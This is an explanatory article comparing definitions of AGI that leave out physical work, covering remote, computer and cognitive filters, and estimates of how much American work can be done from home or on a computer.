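# Defining AGI by remote or purely cognitive work

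## What does it mean to define AGI by the work a computer user could do?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system with abilities about as broad as a person's, in contrast to a program that can only play chess or read X-rays. Researchers and companies do not agree on a more exact meaning. Some define AGI by a profile of mental abilities, some by how efficiently a system picks up new skills, and some by the paid work it could do. The choice affects whether current systems count as AGI. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) used several families of definition to assess the claim that current generative AI is already AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held only under definitions based on task performance. Under work-based definitions, the question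 could not be settled for lack of evidence that the systems could replace workers. One person did all the scoring, so the details are open to dispute, but it is easy to believe that the result depends on the type of definition.

Work-based definitions also differ in what they count as work. An all-work definition requires AGI to do every kind of paid work, including in-person work, which needs a body or a presence at a particular place. A computer-work definition requires only what a person could do with a computer and an internet connection, or only cognitive work, which excludes jobs such as roofing, cooking and driving a bus.

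### What OpenAI's charter leaves blank

The best-known work-based definition comes from OpenAI's 2018 charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In 2026 the company published new principles that put less weight on AGI, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026). The charter's definition is still a good place to start, because it has all the parts that a work-based definition needs but leaves most of them unspecified.

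Defining AGI by work requires a denominator, meaning the total body of work used to calculate the AI system's share. In OpenAI's charter, the denominator is "economically valuable work". The company names no set of jobs and makes no exception for physical work, so on a plain reading the definition covers all economically valuable work.

The definition also needs a threshold, the share of the work that the system must be able to do. OpenAI's charter sets it at "most", which presumably means more than half, though the charter gives no number. What counts as half also depends on how one measures the work.

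The standard of quality is also unclear. "Outperform humans" could refer to the average worker, a trained professional or the best in the field, and a system that beats a mediocre bookkeeper may well lose to a good one. Aguilera Briones makes the same complaint about "better than the average human at cognitive tasks", which doesn't specify which humans, which tasks, or what conditions of access and effort. The system must also be "highly autonomous", so one that needs a person's approval for every step might produce excellent work and still fall short.

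Researchers at OpenAI have since built a test that sets a standard of quality. For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) recruited professionals with an average of 14 years' experience and took real pieces of work from their jobs. Other experts in the same occupation then ranked unlabeled versions by the human and the AI system. The test therefore compares AI systems with experienced professionals on individual tasks. Matching the professionals on these tasks falls short of doing their jobs, because the instructions give the system the full context of each task, which a worker often has to find out.

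### Jobs, tasks or wages

Work can be counted in occupations or tasks. An occupation is a kind of job, such as nurse, and a task is one activity within it, such as updating a patient's record. Most research on automation takes both from O*NET, a database sponsored by the US Department of Labor, covering 923 occupations and more than 19,000 task statements. For accountants and auditors, O*NET OnLine's *How do they match* lists tasks such as computing taxes owed, reporting audit findings and recommending changes in financial activities to management. O*NET describes American jobs, so the shares of work that researchers calculate from it are for the US.

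Whether an AI system can do "most" work can depend on whether work is measured by jobs or by wages. *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* (Dingel and Neiman, 2020) estimates that people could do 37% of American jobs entirely from home. In the area around Durham and Chapel Hill, North Carolina, the figure was 46% of jobs but 57% of wages, because the jobs that people can do from home tend to pay better. An AI system that outperformed humans at exactly that work and nothing else would meet OpenAI's threshold in Durham if work were measured by wages, but not if it were measured by jobs. The phrase "economically valuable" in OpenAI's charter seems to favour wages, and Patwardhan and colleagues ranked occupations by total wages when choosing which to test, but the charter doesn't specify a measure.

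The share of work that can be done remotely also depends on whether one counts tasks or whole jobs. The research organisation Epoch AI used a language model, GPT-4o, to label every task in O*NET and found that people could do about 34% of them remotely. Yet only about 13% of occupations had all five of their most important tasks labelled as remote. Most jobs mix remote and in-person tasks, so a count by task includes the remote part of a mixed job, whereas a count by whole job leaves that job out entirely. The exact figures deserve some caution because humans checked only a small random selection of the model's labels, but the gap between them is too wide to be due to labelling errors alone.

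### Home, computer, mind

People can leave physical work out of the denominator in at least three ways, and they often write as if the three were the same.

The home filter keeps remote-capable work, meaning work that a person could do entirely from home, whether or not anyone does so now. Dingel and Neiman applied it by looking for conditions that rule out working from home. They excluded an occupation if O*NET's surveys showed that people in it work outdoors every day, or that "operating vehicles, mechanized devices, or equipment" is very important to the job. They counted all remaining occupations as remote-capable, which is why they call their estimate an upper bound.

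The computer filter selects work by the tools used to do it. In GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues had GPT-4o label each O*NET task as digital or not, then weighted the tasks by frequency, importance and relevance. They called an occupation "predominantly digital" if digital tasks made up at least 60% of the weighted total. An occupation can therefore pass even if up to 40% of that total comes from tasks that can't be done on a computer.

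The cognitive filter keeps work whose output depends on thinking and communicating rather than on moving or handling things, regardless of where the work is done or what tools it uses. Some of that work happens face to face. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), which proposes defining AGI by mental abilities, gives the clearest reasoning for this filter. It leaves out motor skills and touch in order to test the mind itself, regardless of the quality of the "actuators or sensors" attached to it. (Actuators are the parts that move, such as hands or motors.) The O*NET database makes a similar division, sorting human abilities into cognitive, psychomotor, physical and sensory, according to a National Academies Press review. Psychomotor abilities, such as keeping a steady hand, combine perception with controlled movement.

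Across the whole economy, the filters mostly give similar results. Patwardhan and colleagues compared their digital shares with a standard measure that economists use to describe what occupations involve, and found that the more digital an occupation was, the higher it scored on non-routine thinking and the lower on manual work. That correlation is probably why people treat the filters as one. But the filters can give different results for a single occupation, as five examples show.

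| Job | Could a person do it from home? | Does the work happen on a computer? | Is it purely cognitive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountant | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Call-centre agent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Classroom teacher | Yes, by the standards of 2020 | Mostly no | Mostly yes |
| Surgeon | No | No | In part |
| Operator of a remotely controlled crane | No | Yes | No |

Accounting is easy to classify as work a computer user could do. GDPval includes accountants in its list of digital occupations, and Dingel and Neiman found that 88% of jobs in business and financial operations could be done remotely.

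Call-centre agents also qualify. O*NET's nearest occupation, customer service representatives, is on GDPval's list. But Patwardhan and colleagues excluded tasks that involve communication between individuals, so the benchmark covers the occupation without the live customer conversations that make up most of the job. The set of work used to define AGI can therefore narrow a second time when researchers turn it into a test.

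GDPval's 44 occupations don't include teachers, surgeons or crane operators, so the table's computer column for those three is based on what the jobs involve.

Dingel and Neiman coded 98% of America's 8.8 million teachers as able to work from home. They thought this sensible because many schools were teaching remotely when they wrote in April 2020. Treating teachers as unable to work from home would have lowered the national share of jobs that can be done from home by about six percentage points. On an ordinary school day, a teacher stands in a room full of children and uses a computer for marks, lesson plans and email. The core of the job is explaining things and noticing who hasn't followed. That is thinking and communicating, so it passes the cognitive filter, except for whatever part of looking after small children requires an adult in the room.

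The surgeon fails the home filter and the computer filter, but also reads scans, decides whether to operate and writes up notes, all of which is cognitive work. How much of surgery stays in the denominator therefore depends on whether one counts occupations or tasks. The same problem arises with nursing. Registered nurses passed GDPval's 60% rule and are among the largest occupations in the test, with total pay of about $323 billion a year. Yet Dingel and Neiman found that only 5% of jobs among healthcare practitioners, the group that includes nurses and surgeons, were remote-capable. Someone who reads that AI does well on "digital occupations" might not realize that the term includes bedside nursing.

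At some ports, crane operators no longer sit in a cab above the containers. GAO (2024), a report from the US Government Accountability Office, describes a terminal where remote crane operators work from a room in the main office, using cameras and sensors. Gibson's *From Ships to Shores* describes cranes controlled by joystick from an operations room. Another terminal tried remote operation, found it slower, and went back to its old equipment. Remote operators receive video and data and send back control signals, so in principle software could do their job with no robot body beyond the crane itself. That puts the job on the computer side. It still fails the home filter, because the job is to operate equipment, and it fails the cognitive filter, because the output is a moved container and the skill is largely psychomotor.

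The usual data would probably miss this. O*NET OnLine's *Crane and Tower Operators* groups port cranes with scrap cranes and woodyard cranes in one occupation. The core tasks, as listed by Irvine Valley College, include moving levers and pressing foot pedals. A model that labels tasks from such descriptions has no information showing that some of the levers are now in an office.

The teacher and the crane operator are classified in opposite ways in every column. Much of the difficulty comes from the word "could". Teaching counts as computer work if one allows the job to be rearranged around a video call and accepts the effect on quality. Epoch AI notes that the pandemic changed people's standards for an adequate remote service, and suggests this as one reason its figures differ from Dingel and Neiman's. Crane work counts as computer work once a port has paid for the cameras needed to operate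 the crane remotely. Each change moves the job into or out of the denominator without changing how much of it is thinking.

### Why leave out physical work at all?

The practical reason for defining AGI this way is how AI has developed. Language models take in and produce text, and with access to software they can also write code, fill in spreadsheets and operate programs. A job whose inputs and outputs are all files therefore needs no new machinery. Physical work needs a robot, and Epoch AI said it asked what would follow from automating remote work alone because general-purpose robotics had lagged. Robots able to clean an ordinary suburban home completely still looked years away.

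Moravec's paradox is an old explanation for the lag. Perception, movement and handling are effortless for people but often take enormous amounts of computation, while mathematics and logic are hard for people but take relatively little. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) puts this gap at several orders of magnitude and builds it into a model of economic growth in which some physical work can stay with humans for a very long time. The size of the gap is an assumption based on rough estimates, and the gap could narrow.

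Testing is also simpler without physical work. An expert can compare two unlabelled spreadsheets at a desk. Comparing two roofs would be harder, and the test would need a robot that can build a roof, which nobody has yet. Patwardhan and colleagues list the absence of manual work among the limitations of GDPval's first version.

These practical reasons differ from the one in *A Definition of AGI*, which excludes physical work on the grounds that intelligence belongs to the mind. On that view, physical work stays excluded however good robots get. If it is excluded only because robots are behind, then a computer-work definition is a stopgap, and physical work should be included once they catch up.

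In November 2026 the newsletter One Useful Thing adopted a computer-only definition to judge a new AI model, and conceded that this left out the physical world, dealings with other people and "most actual jobs", in which using a computer is one task among many. A system could therefore easily meet such a definition and still be unable to do most of what people are paid for. How much easier the definition is to meet, and how many years sooner AGI is expected as a result, depends on how much of the economy it still covers. Its usefulness for thinking about risk is a separate question, because a system that cannot lift a box might still be able to write malicious code or do the research that leads to its successor.

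## Which definitions of AGI leave out physical work, and how are they worded?

The term AGI originally covered more than desk work. Mark Gubrud, who first used it in a 1997 paper on military technologies, meant systems usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need human intelligence. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, notes in a briefing that this definition came from work on international security. Factories and armies depend on people who lift, drive and repair things, so Gubrud's definition probably covered almost all work.

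Shane Legg, now at Google DeepMind, coined the term again in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's paper, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). He and Ben Goertzel then spread it among computer scientists with a narrower meaning: a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can. Later definitions have mostly excluded physical work by using the word "cognitive" or a near equivalent such as "intellectual", "non-physical" or "remote".

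### Why "cognitive" and not "physical"?

In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind reviewed nine earlier formulations of AGI and drew six principles from them. One principle is that a definition should cover cognitive tasks, meaning non-physical ones, and should not require a robot body. Their reasons are that most definitions already take this approach and that AI's physical abilities lag behind its other abilities. They add that physical skill would make a system more general but shouldn't be a prerequisite for AGI.

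The first of these reasons would no longer apply once robots improved. The claim that physical skill is optional would still apply, but Morris and colleagues only suggest this and barely argue for it. They do require a system to be able to learn new tasks and know when to ask a person for help, so a program that only repeats today's desk work wouldn't qualify.

*A Definition of AGI* requires an AI system to match "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It scores systems on ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognition that psychologists built from a century of test results. Each ability, such as reasoning, long-term memory storage or visual processing, counts for a tenth of the score, and 100% signifies AGI. One of the ten, speed, involves a little motor control, as much as a computer user needs. Its tests include how fast the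 system can move a mouse pointer, and a sample task is to draw as many circles as possible in 20 seconds.

*A Definition of AGI* lists the missing bodily abilities as a limitation. Because its subject is "human-level AI, not economy-level AI", it also leaves out the professional know-how that work-based definitions include. A system could therefore score 100% without knowing how to audit a company, which many well-educated adults don't know either. The paper uses a separate term, "Replacement AI", for an AI that does almost every task better and more cheaply than people, and this category includes physical tasks.

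Google DeepMind's newer framework, by Burnell and colleagues, divides general intelligence into ten faculties. One is "generation", the ability to produce outputs such as speech, text, computer control and motor movements. A system without a body could presumably do well on the outputs other than movement, so the framework probably doesn't require robotics. Still, it is looser about movement than the 2023 principle that definitions of AGI should leave out physical tasks, and Morris, Legg and Allan Dafoe co-authored the papers behind both.

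Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar's 2023 definition, quoted in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), also counts only cognitive skills. But it requires an AI to perform all of them "better than the smartest humans", a far harder test than matching a well-educated adult.

### Definitions that describe a remote worker

Some authors describe a worker instead of a set of mental abilities. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* of a "drop-in remote worker", an AI agent that joins a company like a new employee, uses the same software as its colleagues and completes long projects by itself. He treated cognitive jobs and jobs that people could do remotely as the same set. The two overlap heavily but aren't identical, as jobs such as surgery show.

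In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, CEO of the AI company Anthropic, repeats a definition of "powerful AI" that he first published in 2024. The system is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields and works on tasks for hours, days or weeks without supervision. It has every interface available to a person working virtually, including text, audio, video, mouse, keyboard and internet access. It has no body, but it can control existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer, order materials and give people directions. In theory, it could also design robots for its own use. Amodei adds that the hardware used for training could run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

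Amodei chose this threshold because he thinks AI at this level could endanger civilisation. The lack of a body is part of his description of a dangerous system, not a way to make the target easier. His wording also covers more physical work than most definitions do, and would include operating the remotely controlled port cranes.

According to *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay arguing against building AGI, full AGI could do your job at least as well as you do if you work mostly by computer or over the phone. More formally, it could do roughly all human intellectual tasks at or above expert level, without help or oversight. The essay treats systems that perform tasks at the level of an average person as a weak form of AGI.

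In One Useful Thing, Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, requires a system to be "as good as most human experts" at most of the intellectual tasks a person can do with a computer. He says he chose this limited form of AGI because AI developers have long been trying to build it. He judged that the model he was reviewing in November 2026 "almost" met this test.

These four definitions differ on whether they include interacting with other people. Mollick explicitly excludes it. *Keep the Future Human* includes jobs done by phone, and Amodei's system can both take directions from people and give them. A call-centre agent's work, though done at a computer, is therefore mostly outside Mollick's definition and inside the other two. Aschenbrenner's remote worker would also have to communicate with its colleagues, at least in writing.

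### The forecasters' version

People who ask others to forecast AGI need a more exact definition, because somebody eventually has to decide whether it has arrived. The most detailed one that leaves out physical work appears in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports on a panel of AI experts and of forecasters with strong track records. The institute asked when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, and gave them these conditions:

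- The AI system is commercially available.
- It outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, judged by 2025 performance, in every primarily non-physical occupation.
- Within each of those occupations, it does so on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour.

The institute excludes physical work in two steps. It first removes occupations that are mainly physical, so no part of a roofer's job counts, not even writing estimates. It then removes the physical tasks from the remaining occupations, so a museum curator's research would count but hanging the pictures would not. Some non-physical work can't be done remotely, and the definition doesn't settle whether an AI system would have to match it. A lawyer's argument in a courtroom, for example, takes hardly any physical effort but requires someone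 to be there.

A footnote to the same article describes the milestone differently, as a commercial AI system outperforming "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Outperforming the top human is much harder than outperforming someone at the 90th percentile, but "the vast majority" of tasks allows the system to do badly in a few occupations, which "every" occupation does not. Forecasters who relied on the footnote could have been predicting a different event from those who relied on the main text.

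### Definitions that count every kind of work

The main definition that covers all work comes from surveys of AI researchers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a survey of researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. The survey asked about "high-level machine intelligence", which it defined as achieved when unaided machines can do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The definition makes no exception for physical tasks.

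A later survey by the research project AI Impacts, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), also asked about "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. It told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption", and to ignore jobs or parts of jobs where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. Before answering, they considered when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated. These steps would have made it hard to answer without thinking of physical jobs.

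A machine that can do literally every task better and more cheaply can also do every occupation, since occupations consist of tasks. But respondents expected full automation of labour about 70 years later than high-level machine intelligence. Although both questions cover all work, asking about jobs instead of tasks evidently made respondents think of different obstacles.

Metaculus, a forecasting website, includes a physical task in its question on the "first general AI system" but not in its question on "weakly general AI". For the first question, a single system must pass tests involving conversation, exam questions and programming, as well as a robotics test in which it assembles a model car from instructions. This tests only a small sample of physical skill, and a robot that passes might still be useless on a building site.

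The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed a similar mixture of five tasks, which Morris and colleagues describe. The tasks include understanding a film and writing a bug-free program of 10,000 lines. Only one, working as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen, requires a robot. It resembles Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's coffee test, in which a machine has to make a cup of coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen.

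It is less clear whether OpenAI's charter leaves out physical work. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that its phrase "economically valuable work" might imply robotics, but they doubt that OpenAI meant this, because the company closed its robotics research division in 2021. The closure is weak evidence, since a company can stop working on robots and still consider them part of its long-term goal. The table follows the charter's plain wording.

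| Definition | Work counted | Threshold | Human standard | Does cost or real use count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues, "Competent AGI" | Cognitive tasks, including learning new ones | Most | Median adult with the relevant skill | No |
| Aschenbrenner, "drop-in remote worker" | Jobs that people could do remotely | Nearly all | A human employee | No |
| Amodei, "powerful AI" | Anything a person working virtually can do, including directing machines | Most relevant fields | Above a Nobel Prize winner | No, but speed and number of copies do |
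| *A Definition of AGI* | Ten cognitive abilities | A score of 100% | Well-educated adult | No |
| Suleyman and Bhaskar | Cognitive skills | All | Better than the smartest people | No |
| *Keep the Future Human*, full AGI | Intellectual tasks | Roughly all | Expert or above | No |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Non-physical tasks in mainly non-physical occupations | 90% of tasks in every such occupation | Top tenth of professionals | Both: a cost cap, and the system must be on sale |
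| One Useful Thing | Intellectual tasks on a computer | Most | As good as most experts | No |
| OpenAI's charter | Economically valuable work | Most | "Humans", unspecified | No |
| *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, high-level machine intelligence | All tasks | Every task | Better than human workers | Cost only: cheaper than people |
| *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, full automation of labour | All occupations | Every occupation | Better than human workers | Cost only: cheaper than people |
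| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | A set of tests, one of them robotic | All the tests | Fixed pass marks | No |

### Same scope, different difficulty

The definitions of Morris and colleagues and of Suleyman and Bhaskar both cover only cognitive tasks, but a system can meet one and not the other. Suppose an AI system does better than 60% of practising accountants, lawyers and programmers, and ranks about as high in most other cognitive work. It would count as Competent AGI under Morris and colleagues' definition but fall far short of Suleyman and Bhaskar's, because thousands of people in each profession still outperform it.

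Morris and colleagues divide AGI into levels. "Emerging" AGI is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. "Competent", "Expert" and "Exceptional" AGI reach at least the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults, and the top level outperforms everyone. In 2023 they rated ChatGPT as Emerging. They thought Competent AGI best matched most existing definitions, but placed the definition in OpenAI's charter two levels higher, at Exceptional. The charter says only "outperform humans", so another reader could also place it at Competent.

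The comparison group matters as much as the percentile. Morris and colleagues compare an AI system with people who have the relevant skill. For English writing, that means literate, fluent English speakers. Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, equivalent to an American high-school diploma. The median adult in that sample has never prepared a company's accounts, so a system could outperform most of the sample on every cognitive faculty and still be worse at accounting than an ordinary accountant. Burnell and colleagues therefore recommend separate tests for any job in which someone plans to use the system.

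Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* that AGI has already arrived, but they use a modest human standard. Johnson, who described their argument for the University of California, reports that they require only the flexible, general competence of an individual human. They don't require a machine to know everything or master every task, because no single person does. Neither this standard nor Aschenbrenner's remote worker requires a body, but a company must be able to give the remote worker a job.

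Words such as "every" and "all" can also raise the threshold. Suppose an AI system outperformed the top tenth of professionals on 95% of tasks in 99 of 100 mainly non-physical occupations, but on only 85% of tasks in the last. It would fail the Forecasting Research Institute's test because of that one occupation, but would easily meet Mollick's "most". *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) defines AGI as AI that can perform all cognitive tasks at human levels and so automate them. In its model, wages stay high as long as automation remains below a certain level, because labour is still scarce. An AI system that does most tasks could therefore lead to a very different economy from one that does all of them.

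The definitions also set different cost limits. For work that costs $100 in human labour, the AI Impacts survey requires a machine to do it for less than $100, whereas the Forecasting Research Institute would accept an AI system that costs up to $500. Most of the other definitions set no limit, so a system that cost $10,000 to do the same work would still qualify.

Only a few definitions depend on whether anyone uses the system. Morris and colleagues deliberately exclude deployment, because law, ethics and public opinion can keep a capable system out of use. The Forecasting Research Institute requires only that the system be on sale. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly considered defining AGI as an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. *A Definition of AGI* objects that narrow technologies such as the iPhone earn billions without being intelligent. The profit test also doesn't address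 physical work, because any kind of work can bring in the money.

### Is a body part of general intelligence?

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has described AGI as able to do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, object that this definition isn't general because it seems to leave out physical tasks such as locomotion. The same objection can be made to all the definitions based on computer work.

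The objection from Goldfeder and colleagues supports all-work definitions less than it seems to, because they don't think people are general either. Evolution has made humans good at what survival required, and they are poor at much else. The world's best chess player, for example, loses to programs that aren't especially hard to write. Adding plumbing and cooking to the list of tasks would therefore still leave a definition centred on humans. Goldfeder and colleagues would rather give up the term AGI and measure how quickly a system learns new and useful tasks. Morris and colleagues accept that physical skill makes a system more general. The two groups disagree mostly about what "general" should commit people to.

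A stronger version of the objection is that a mind without a body isn't fully intelligent. Chen and colleagues reply that Stephen Hawking interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesized speech, and nobody thought him less intelligent for it. They conclude that intelligence doesn't require motor ability.

Hawking's example counts against the claim that an intelligent being must be able to move well. It doesn't show that intelligence can develop without a body, because he lost the use of his as an adult, after years of handling objects and moving around. Morris and colleagues allow that a system may need experience in the physical world to acquire the knowledge behind some cognitive tasks. If so, developers might have to train AI systems in robots to reach AGI, but the test itself could stay cognitive. Developers would notice if a system lacked the necessary experience,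 because it would fail those tasks.

Hawking's example also doesn't justify leaving physical work out of a definition based on jobs. He could do theoretical physics without moving, but he couldn't have fitted a kitchen, however intelligent he was. Anyone who defines AGI by work needs another reason to exclude physical jobs, such as the slower progress of robots or, for Amodei, the danger that a system could pose without a body of its own.

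## How much work can be done from home or on a computer?

Estimates of the share of American work that people could do from home range from about 13% to 46%. The estimates vary partly because researchers counted different things (occupations, tasks, jobs or wages) and partly because they set different standards for how well a person must be able to do a job remotely for it to qualify.

The best-known estimate, by Dingel and Neiman, is that 37% of jobs can be done from home. They published it in April 2020, when governments were telling people to stay at home, and designed their method to estimate how much of the economy could carry on, not to study AI.

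### Ruling out jobs one condition at a time

O*NET doesn't record whether people can do a job from home, so Dingel and Neiman used the answers to two of its surveys to rule jobs out. Daily outdoor work and operating vehicles are only two of their 15 conditions. From the survey on working conditions, they ruled out an occupation if its workers typically:

- use email less than once a month
- work outdoors every day
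- deal with violent people at least once a week
- spend most of their time walking or running
- spend most of their time wearing protective or safety equipment
- risk minor burns, cuts, bites or stings at least once a week
- come into contact with disease or infection at least once a week

Using the survey on work activities, they ruled out an occupation if any of these eight activities was very important to it: general physical activity, moving objects, controlling machines other than computers, operating vehicles or mechanised equipment, working directly with the public, repairing mechanical equipment, repairing electronic equipment, and inspecting equipment, structures or materials.

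Meeting any one of the 15 conditions was enough to rule out a whole occupation. Weekly contact with infection ruled out nursing, for example, even though a nurse may spend hours a day at a screen.

Dingel and Neiman then matched each occupation to government counts of its workers and their pay. The remaining occupations account for 37% of workers and, assuming that people in every occupation work the same hours, 46% of pay. These figures imply that the average job that can be done remotely pays about 45% more than the average job that can't.

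All jobs in computing and mathematics were classed as possible to do from home, along with 97% of legal jobs and 65% of office and administrative ones. The share was 28% in sales, 3% in transport, and zero in both construction and food preparation and serving.

Dingel and Neiman call 37% an upper bound because their conditions ignore many things that make working from home difficult but not impossible. For example, no condition covers the need to watch small children, so the study counts childcare workers as able to work from home. It also counts ushers and couriers, which is plainly wrong.

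Some jobs are also wrongly excluded. Travel agents, fundraisers, telephone operators and tax examiners all fail the test, probably because the condition about working with the public doesn't distinguish phone contact from in-person contact. The 37% is therefore not a strict upper bound. But the paper also reports a second estimate, for which each author scored every occupation by hand as 0, 0.5 or 1. The authors agreed about 85% of the time, and their averaged scores came to 32% of jobs and 42% of wages. That suggests more jobs were wrongly included than wrongly excluded, so "upper bound" is fair as an approximation.

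In the first week of April 2020, two online surveys found more home working than the 37% ceiling seems to allow. In one, respondents did over 60% of their working hours at home. Dingel and Neiman attribute this to people doing whatever parts of their jobs they could instead of losing them, and add that people who can work from home may be more likely to answer online surveys. If the first explanation is right, the other 63% of jobs must include a good deal of work that can be done remotely.

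The same method gives lower figures for poorer countries. The share is under 25% of jobs in Mexico and Turkey, compared with more than 40% in Sweden and the United Kingdom. A separate study found shares of 5% to 23% in ten developing economies, using surveys from those countries instead of assuming that jobs there resemble American ones.

### Counting tasks instead of jobs

Epoch AI classified 34% of tasks as remote. It wanted to show which work AI agents that can operate a computer might soon take over, so it counted a task as remote if a person could do it entirely from home with digital tools, a computer and an internet connection. All five of the most important tasks were remote in only 13% of occupations, and the top three were remote in only 18%.

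The 13% is low, but it is much higher than it would be if remote tasks were scattered randomly across occupations. In that case, fewer than 1% of occupations would have five remote tasks out of five, and about 4% would have three out of three. Remote tasks instead cluster in certain occupations, as one would expect with jobs such as accounting and programming. Even so, most remote tasks are probably in jobs that also require some in-person work. If occupations have similar numbers of tasks, the 13% could hold at most about two-fifths of all remote tasks.

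The 34% of tasks and the 37% of jobs are close mostly by coincidence, so they do little to confirm each other. The 37% is more comparable to Epoch AI's 13% or 18% of occupations, which are much lower.

Part of the gap arises because Dingel and Neiman counted teachers as able to work remotely, by the looser standards of 2020. Given a task description without the context of a pandemic, GPT-4o would probably label most of a teacher's day as in-person work. Epoch AI adds that medical care by video may have been worse than care in a clinic in ways that official output statistics didn't record.

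The two tests also start from opposite assumptions. Dingel and Neiman treat an occupation as remote-capable unless some condition rules it out, while Epoch AI counts an occupation only if five separate tasks all pass. Suppose an office manager does the accounts, answers email, books travel, orders supplies and greets visitors. Greeting visitors excludes the job from Epoch AI's 13%, but the job may well meet none of Dingel and Neiman's conditions for ruling it out.

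The studies also weight work differently. Dingel and Neiman give an occupation with three million workers a thousand times the weight of one with three thousand. Epoch AI's 34% is a plain count, in which every task is equal however many people do it and however long it takes. This can matter a lot. Imagine an economy of 10 accountants and 90 cooks, where each occupation has ten tasks. All the accountants' tasks are remote, and so is one of the cooks', which is ordering ingredients and takes up 5% of their time. Then:

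- 55% of the tasks are remote (11 out of 20)
- 10% of the jobs are entirely remote
- 14.5% of the working hours go on remote tasks

All three figures are correct, but only the last measures how much of the economy's work is remote. In the real economy, the error could be in either direction, and Epoch AI doesn't say how large it is. It still uses 34% as the remote share of work when estimating how automating that work would affect growth.

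Epoch AI asked the better question for an AI milestone, because AGI should presumably have to meet the standard customers expect in an ordinary year, and automation usually reaches a job one task at a time. Dingel and Neiman have the better weights, because a definition of AGI based on economic value ought to count jobs more heavily when they employ more people and pay more. Neither gives the share of paid hours, or of pay, that goes to tasks a person could do at a computer to normal standards, which is the figure a computer-work definition needs.

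The low figures are the relevant ones for a "drop-in remote worker" milestone, because such a worker has to take over a whole job. If the job must be one that a person could already do from home, without anyone rearranging it, then 13% to 18% of occupations may be a better estimate than 34% of tasks. These figures also give every occupation equal weight, so the share of workers could be quite different.

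### What counts as a digital occupation?

Patwardhan and colleagues partly addressed the weighting problem when they chose occupations for GDPval. Their 60% rule for digital occupations gives more weight to tasks that workers do more often and that matter more to the job.

Suppose a hospital ward manager has five tasks, with these made-up weights:

| Task | Weight | Digital? |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping patient records up to date | 30 | Yes |
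| Planning staff shifts | 20 | Yes |
| Ordering supplies | 15 | Yes |
| Checking on patients | 25 | No |
| Showing new staff how to do procedures | 10 | No |

The job's digital tasks add up to 65, so it passes GDPval's screen. It fails Epoch AI's test because two of its top five tasks happen on the ward, and it fails Dingel and Neiman's because of the risk of infection. The closest real job is registered nursing.

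A 60% rule is reasonable for choosing which occupations to test, since a benchmark needs jobs with plenty of digital work. It would be a poor way to measure how much work is digital. Adding up the pay of every occupation that passed would count the ward manager's whole salary, including the part paid for checking on patients, but none of the pay from an occupation with 59% digital tasks. Small changes in the labels or weights could also move large occupations in or out of the total.

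Other estimates come from workers themselves. In Pew Research Center's *Does working from home make work-family balance easier?* (2026), 35% of working parents surveyed said their job could mostly be done from home. The share among employees in general was almost the same as Dingel and Neiman's, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *36.9 percent of wage and salary workers could work at home*, which covers 2024–25.

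That match is less reassuring than it looks, because Dingel and Neiman measured whether an entire job can be done at home, and someone might truthfully say they could work at home when only part of their job can be done there. The survey answers have also changed. In 2017–18 only 29% of employees said they could work at home, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *29 percent of wage and salary workers could work at home* (2019). The mix of occupations can't have changed enough in seven years to explain the rise of eight percentage points since then. More likely, employers learned during the pandemic to run jobs remotely and some of them kept doing it. Occupation-based estimates don't capture this kind of change, because the conditions they depend on, such as working outdoors, stay much the same.

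### How many people actually work from home?

Far fewer people work from home than could. The official monthly survey asks whether people teleworked or worked at home for pay in a particular week. In March 2026, 22.6% of workers had, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *22.6 percent of workers teleworked in March 2026* (2026). The 2025 average was 22.4%, or about 35 million people. According to Bureau figures, 10.5% of workers teleworked for all their hours that year and 11.9% for some of them. The 10.5% is the fair comparison with Dingel and Neiman's 37%.

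Other surveys also find that about one worker in ten is fully remote. *All Full-Time Wage and Salary Workers* (Barrero, Bloom and Davis, 2026) puts the share at 11.1% of full-time employees for May 2026. The monthly figure moved between 10% and 13% in the first five months of the year, so a single month is weak evidence. On the Census Bureau's looser measure, 12.9% of workers reported mostly working from home in 2025, up from 5.7% in 2019 (Boston 25 News, *Where Americans are still working from home*).

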